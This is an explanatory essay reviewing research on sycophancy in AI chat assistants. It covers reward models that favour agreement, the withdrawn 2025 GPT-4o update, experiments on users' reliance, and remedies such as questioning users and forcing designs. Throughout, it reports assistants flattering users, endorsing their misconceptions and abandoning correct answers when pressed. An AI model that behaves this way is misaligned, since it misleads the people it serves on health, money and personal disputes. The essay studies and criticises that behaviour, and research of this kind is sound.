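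In this example with invented inputs, the tenant says she owes nothing for the scratches, and the model wrongly agrees with her 30% of the time before preference training. The table shows how often it would agree afterwards.

| Training strength (*β*) | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
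| 10 | 76% | 5% |

A 55% preference for the mistaken answer would be hard to notice in a handful of comparisons, yet strong training turns an occasional mistake into the usual answer. The same training nearly eliminates the mistake if raters slightly prefer the correct answer, so preference training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake or to replies that correct it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several replies. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on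 the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others.

These reward models favoured the truth on most questions, but training an assistant with them would still make its answers worse on a large minority. Users cannot tell whether their question is in that minority.

### What raters choose

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Anthropic, estimated how much different features of an answer affect whether people prefer it. The researchers used 15,000 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive.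 Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much the reward model favors agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

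Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They weren't the people who held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes suggest that they were fooled by convincing falsehoods rather than pleased by agreement. Better-informed raters might fix that problem, but not the problem of people enjoying agreement.

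*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of preference data and separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. The researchers work at Meta, which makes its own assistants. In HH-RLHF, the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the gap came from cases where the agreement was warranted.

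When users made invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the kind of case that matters to the tenant, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, larger than the averages. It was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

One possible reason is that the raters differed. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for research on diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows most when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. The pattern fits this conjecture, but the collections also differ in the questions people asked and the instructions they followed.

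### Agreement before preference training

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers have released the version from each stage of training. The table shows sycophancy scores just before and after preference training.

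| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Social sycophancy | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues attribute it more to the examples developers choose for that stage than to users' preferences.

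That conclusion may understate the effect of preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models wrote a sizeable portion of those examples, and those models had themselves been through preference training. Raters who prefer agreement could make one model more agreeable, and its example answers could pass that tendency on to the next. The training loop would then continue even in a model whose own preference stage did not make it more agreeable, although nobody has traced this happening.

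In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. They examined 13 versions of models from five families and found two behaviours with different origins. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Models mostly didn't start abandoning right answers when the user objected until after later training.

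When the user replied to a correct answer with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, the fully or partly trained models switched to that option 61% to 100% of the time. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed 12% to 52% of their answers. Most of the models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as readily as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

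But preference training didn't consistently make models more likely to back down either. Tülu 3 models were most likely to back down after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made them less likely to. OLMo 2 models backed down more often after each stage of training. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether the training includes human preferences.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions or standard tests on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Sharma and colleagues studied a commercial model, Claude 2, and also found mixed results. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But it was already sycophantic before that stage, and some kinds of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used its reward model to select the best of several answers from an earlier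 model.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to the company's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

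OpenAI trains its models partly on signals such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. It attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update, according to a forum thread on *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that quotes the company. The buttons collect the kind of rating that Shapira and colleagues worry about, because users judge answers to their own questions. Users also judge them straight away, so the tenant would press thumbs-up on the evening the chatbot took her side, weeks before her landlord produced photographs of the scratches.

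Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model seemed "slightly off".

This is stronger evidence about a commercial assistant than the experiments on small open models, because OpenAI itself blamed its use of feedback. But outsiders can't rerun the training to check how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI also had some reason to prefer this explanation, since relying too heavily on users' ratings sounds better than trying to keep people chatting.

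When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had come to depend on it. OpenAI had already removed the most flattering version in April, so the protesters were not asking for that version back. The protest suggests that some people badly wanted the model's manner, but we can't tell how many, because satisfied or indifferent users had no reason to speak up. The protesters may also have missed its writing style or simply its familiarity.

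### Did companies train for agreement?

The protest and the experiments in which people trusted and chose agreeable chatbots are evidence about what users want, but they don't show what any company tried to build. A developer might train a model to agree on purpose, train it for high ratings and get agreement as a side effect, or unknowingly copy agreement from another model's answers.

The GPT-4o update fits the second description, since OpenAI said that it had trained on users' ratings and had not intended the result. The evidence for deliberate training is weaker. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained models to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account, reported second-hand, and it concerns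 only remarks about a user's personality, which is a different matter from telling her that she is right about her landlord.

Training an assistant towards goals that sound harmless can also make it more agreeable. Many developers now use language models to rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for ones likely to make such a rater favour sycophancy, and selected 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. A small Llama model trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played them down. When the researchers picked values at random instead, the effect went in both directions. Still, a developer who asks for a kind assistant could get a slightly more sycophantic one, even without using feedback from users.

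Product features can also make assistants more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Companies have good commercial reasons to offer assistants that remember their users, and greater agreement may be an unintended side effect.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, developed OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, yet both models scored high on every test of sycophancy. Evidently, developers don't need a profit motive to produce an agreeable model. That motive may have more effect on whether anyone spends money on making the model less agreeable.

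### Will competition fix it?

Cheng and colleagues think that market forces alone are unlikely to make assistants less agreeable, because agreement attracts users and keeps them. They suggest that regulators could require sycophancy tests before a model is released. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to gain from the extra use, while users are the most likely to be harmed.

Defenders of the industry can reply that developers study the problem and publish what they find, that flattery damages their reputation, and that professional customers will leave if answers are wrong. The evidence partly supports this reply. Researchers at Anthropic published the 2023 study, and researchers at Meta wrote the 2026 study of preference data. The GPT-4o episode embarrassed OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to The Decoder. Public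 criticism may also have improved OpenAI's explanation of the episode. The programmer Simon Willison had called its first post "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) he welcomed the much fuller account that followed.

However, the rollback shows only that a company will remove flattery that people notice and find annoying. It gives little evidence about ordinary agreement, which people seem to like. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants trusted the ordinary assistant more than the objective one, although the objective one was much better at keeping correct answers under pressure. A company that relied only on users' reactions would have removed the April update and kept the ordinary assistant.

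Professional customers may give developers a stronger incentive to improve accuracy, but mainly for work such as programming, where errors soon show. Someone who asks about a quarrel has no contract to cancel if the advice is bad, so developers could improve accuracy in programming while leaving personal advice much as it was.

Independent tests published in 2026 suggest that the problem persists despite years of attention. In March, Cheng and colleagues published tests of 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. On general advice questions, the models were 38 to 55 percentage points more agreeable than humans, according to The Decoder. Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant, which often failed to give the right answer under pressure, ran on the newer GPT-5.4-mini.

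The models differed much more on the Reddit disputes. Gemini sided with the writer in 18% of cases, DeepSeek in 76% and Qwen in 79%. If commercial pressure determined how sycophantic assistants were, competing products should be more alike. Anyone can also download DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models with the highest scores, so their developers don't necessarily gain when people spend longer talking to them. These differences suggest that developers have considerable freedom to reduce sycophancy, at least in disputes of this kind.

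These tests each measured their models only once, so they can't show whether competition is making assistants more or less agreeable. A developer's own published score wouldn't settle this either, because the result depends so much on the test. In Yang and colleagues' study, the finished version of SmolLM3 scored 43% for dropping right answers, 75% for social sycophancy and 92% for agreeing with opinions. Its developer could accurately report any one of these scores, and each would give a very different impression of the model. The defenders' case would be much stronger if outsiders ran the same set of tests on each new model from a company and found that the scores kept falling.

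Some remedies look easy to implement. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less favourable to sycophancy by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that developers could subtract from an answer's score when the answer agrees with a user's mistake. They designed it to stop sycophancy from growing while changing the rest of training as little as possible. They haven't tested it in training, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

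The mistake is hard to recognise. A program can check an answer about Napoleon against an encyclopedia, but it has no photograph against which to check an answer about the tenant's wall. Even agreement can be hard to detect. Shapira and colleagues note that a soft endorsement may look much like a neutral reply. If a developer penalised all agreement, the assistant would learn to contradict the tenant even when she was right.

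## What helps users keep their judgement?

Each explanation for chatbot users' poor results suggests its own remedy. If chatbots lack information about the user, then chatbots that ask for it should help more. If people stop thinking once they see an answer, making them think first should help. If agreement misleads people, they should do better with an assistant that agrees less. Trials of these remedies also test the explanations. Whether people like a remedy also matters, because they can switch to another chatbot if it annoys them.

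### Assistants that ask questions first

The symptom-checker trial by Breda and colleagues is the best evidence that a chatbot diagnoses better when it asks questions. One version worked through a doctor's standard questions, such as when the problem started and what makes it worse, in at most six turns. The versions that interviewed people included the right diagnosis in their five suggestions about 72% to 78% of the time. Newer Gemini models given the same conversations did only slightly better, so a better model could not make up for much of what the user had left out.

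A model's questions help only if users answer them. One user typed "Fatigue". The model replied with questions about how long it had lasted, how severe it was and any other symptoms, and the user typed "Headache". A doctor had diagnosed this user with Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition, but the clinicians who reviewed the conversation found too little information in it to support that diagnosis.

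In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied whether people put up with being questioned by a chatbot. In interviews with ten people with unexplained symptoms, eight preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering. But when a later version put its questions within or after long answers, only one person in ten replied to them directly. One participant took them for "some rhetorical questions to consider".

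Sayres and colleagues then moved the chatbot's questions into a separate column, next to a provisional answer. They had 130 people try this version and ordinary Gemini, in random order, on their own health questions. People found the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for using either in future. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the two chatbots also differed in layout, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

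Medical interviews therefore seem to improve the chatbot's answer without putting people off. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, people were also more satisfied with the structured versions, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. None of these trials tested whether users got better at judging the answer.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on everyday decisions such as renting a flat or planning a trip. Each of 180 people worked through three decisions with an assistant that either answered straight away or first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers wrote the answers in advance with a language model. One of each person's three answers met every requirement in the brief, and the other two each broke one. For example, a brief might call for a smart lock within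 a week. The assistant asks whether the user would rather fit the lock herself, she says yes, and it recommends one that she can fit but that takes two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the answer (out of 100) | 61 | 68 |

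People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also checked its answers less and accepted more of both the sound and the flawed ones. Although they relied on the assistant more, their general trust in it was not measurably higher.

Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable. The assistant used people's stated preferences when it had asked for them and otherwise picked an option at random, so people it hadn't questioned had more reason to want changes. But that doesn't fully explain why people who answered questions were less likely to point out the flaw when it was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about (23%) than when it was in a part it hadn't asked about (37%). Being asked about something seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it properly.

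People accepted 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them, so questions would have to prevent a quarter of all flawed answers to keep the number of accepted ones from rising. The medical interviews probably prevented a larger share of errors. If the 27.57% gain that Breda and colleagues report is relative, their interviews cut the share of missed diagnoses by roughly 40%. This comparison is rough because the two tasks are very different, but it suggests that questions are worthwhile when missing information is a major cause of error and may backfire when it isn't.

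An interview can also pick up opinions that mislead the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the model recommended care within a day or two, instead of a visit to an emergency department, for more than half of emergencies. In borderline cases, its recommendations were much more likely to change when friends or family played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and the changes were mostly towards less urgent care. A good interviewer would ask a patient when her headache started and give little weight to her husband's view that it is nothing.

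### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is psychologists' term for a design that interrupts quick, automatic judgement. Doctors use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three on 199 online workers, whose task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong.

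In the first design, people made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their choice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who got the suggestion and explanation immediately. The main comparison combines the three designs, so it doesn't show how much committing to an answer first contributed. But Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

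Even with the forcing designs, people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, which they found more difficult and trusted less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs, though they arguably needed the help least.

Physicians in the CORA study also answered before they saw the AI's answer, and they still changed some right answers to wrong ones. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they can still trust the AI's answer over their own.

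In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a less demanding version with a modern writing assistant. The assistant produced a plan and a draft of a document, such as a report on product reviews. Before reading the draft, some of the 214 participants answered short questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if one step were different, some did both and some did neither.

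Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the work feel harder. This suggests that the trade-off Buçinca and colleagues found can be avoided. Doing both exercises didn't help further and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that relied on its users' preferences would probably pick the less effective exercise.

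Forcing designs don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing first also carries a risk in a conversation, because a chatbot that reads the user's answer may simply echo it. The meal experiment avoided this because its simulated AI suggested the same replacement whatever people had chosen. In the number game by Batista and Griffiths, players committed to a guess in every round but shared it with the chatbot, which gave most of them examples that fitted the guess. The tenant who wants to know about her deposit would therefore do better to write down her own view and keep it out of the question. She could describe the wall, including the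 scratches, and ask what a landlord may charge for.

This remedy addresses how much effort people put into a decision as they make it. People need practice to keep a skill over the longer term, and the trials in which students got hints instead of answers are better evidence for that.

### Assistants that agree less

A test of this remedy has to measure whether users become more accurate, because a model can agree less without helping them. In the number game, the clearest case, players did better with a chatbot that tried to disprove their guesses than with the ordinary version. They did much better with one that ignored their guesses and showed random examples.

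So ignoring the player's opinion worked better than opposing it. One likely reason is that a counterexample chosen to disprove one guess can fit another. Someone who thinks the numbers go up by two might see 2-8-14 and decide instead that they go up in equal steps. A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both. If this holds outside the game, an assistant that argues with everything the user believes would help less than one that reaches its own view.

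Batista and Griffiths didn't report how much players liked each chatbot, but the most effective version may also have been the least pleasant. Of the people who got random examples, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Some may have found it discouraging to be wrong every time.

The benefit looks smaller in more realistic work. A less agreeable assistant improved accuracy at most modestly on the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, and did not improve the emails in Naveed and Fain's. Neither task resembles a quarrel, where agreement may do more harm, and the quarrel experiments had no right answer for participants to find.

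How much people mind a reduction in flattery seems to depend on how flattering the assistant was to begin with. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one, so a developer could remove the extra flattery and please users too. The lower ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective assistant suggest that reducing flattery below the ordinary level is harder.

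Warmth can make people accept more wrong answers, as it did in the trivia experiment, so making an assistant warmer to soften its disagreement can be risky. It may be safer to supply the fact that the user is missing. The chatbot that suggested a man time himself on one counting job before taking more gave him a way to find out whether he was wrong, without first telling him that he was.

### Warnings and training

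General warnings, which companies could give instead of changing their assistants, haven't worked well. The warning in the cockpit study didn't stop people from following the aid's wrong instructions, and labelling advice as AI-written didn't weaken its influence in the quarrel experiments.

Warnings about a particular answer work better, as the red highlighting did in the vehicle experiment. Unlike a notice at the bottom of every page, they appear when the user can act on them and show what needs checking.

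Research on medical training similarly suggests that people who know about a bias won't necessarily remember it when they need to. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interventions at the moment of diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than courses on common errors of reasoning did. These studies concern doctors' own reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about a class on chatbots.

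According to *AI Watchdog*, five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. People have little reason to check an explanation if that takes as long as doing the task themselves. Training might therefore help more by teaching quick checks, such as looking up one measurement on the manufacturer's website, than by teaching people to be suspicious.

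### Can people spot flattery by themselves?

Some users have found several ways to keep their judgement. In the Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues analysed, users described testing ChatGPT on subjects they already knew, comparing its answers with Google, books or other chatbots, and rephrasing a question to see if the answer changed. Some pretended to be somebody else to hide whose work the chatbot was evaluating.

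Asking a question both ways is the easiest of these checks. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. The tenant could ask the chatbot about the dispute again as if she were the landlord. If it agreed with both sides, she would learn that its support meant little, though she still wouldn't know who was right.

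These checks require knowledge or effort, and people often turn to a chatbot because they lack one or the other. A programmer can tell that praise for his bad code is empty, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness can't judge the answer that way, and someone who feels wronged may not want to question an answer that takes their side.

Experiments are less encouraging than these posts. People in the quarrel experiments often mistook agreement for objectivity, and some of Carro's participants went along with her agreeable chatbot even though they thought it was unreliable.

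Reddit users also recommended ways to stop the flattery, such as giving the chatbot a critical persona or writing to it in a commanding tone. Their posts are weak evidence that these methods work. There is some support from the number game, where instructing the chatbot to challenge players' guesses more than doubled the share who found the rule. But the researchers wrote those instructions for a single task, and users would have to know they needed them.

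### Developers' written rules

Since few users will protect themselves, keeping their judgement depends largely on how developers want their assistants to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend improves their lives, not out of compulsion.

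OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI writes that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", and that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. In October 2025 it added a section intended to discourage behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Neither company wants to prevent all reliance, so each needs a way to tell good reliance from bad. Anthropic's test is whether the person "would endorse" the reliance "on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If the same person had said they wanted to become a better programmer, they might not endorse relying on the assistant for finished code.

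Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula every month and checks the totals against her till, but never learns to write the formula herself. If somebody told her she would struggle without the chatbot, she would probably say she would rather spend her time running the shop. Her reliance passes the test because she knows what she is giving up and thinks the trade is worth it.

The tenant asks the same chatbot about each new letter from her landlord, and it takes her side every time. She has stopped discussing the dispute with her sister, who tends to ask awkward questions. Suppose she learned that the chatbot would have supported the landlord if he had asked first, and that a free advice line would have told her in ten minutes that she was responsible for the scratches. She would probably wish she had called the advice line, so her reliance on the chatbot fails the test.

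She would give that answer only after learning those facts. A day earlier, she might have praised the chatbot, just as some Claude users gave good ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them. Reflection is therefore a useful test only if the person knows what she has lost by relying on the chatbot. People can click a thumbs-up button without knowing this.

Some cases are difficult even when the user is well informed. An isolated or traumatised user, like some of those on Reddit, might know that the chatbot agrees with nearly everything and still prefer it to having nobody to talk to. Whether that reliance is harmful depends partly on whether the user could find better company, which a chatbot can't reliably detect.

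A company's written rules state how it intends its models to behave, but they aren't evidence that the models behave that way. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. More than a year later, Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant, which ran on a newer OpenAI model, still often gave in to a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer.

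Researchers could test the endorsement rule directly by recording what people decide with a chatbot's help, then a month later showing them the facts it left out and asking whether they would want to rely on it in the same way again.
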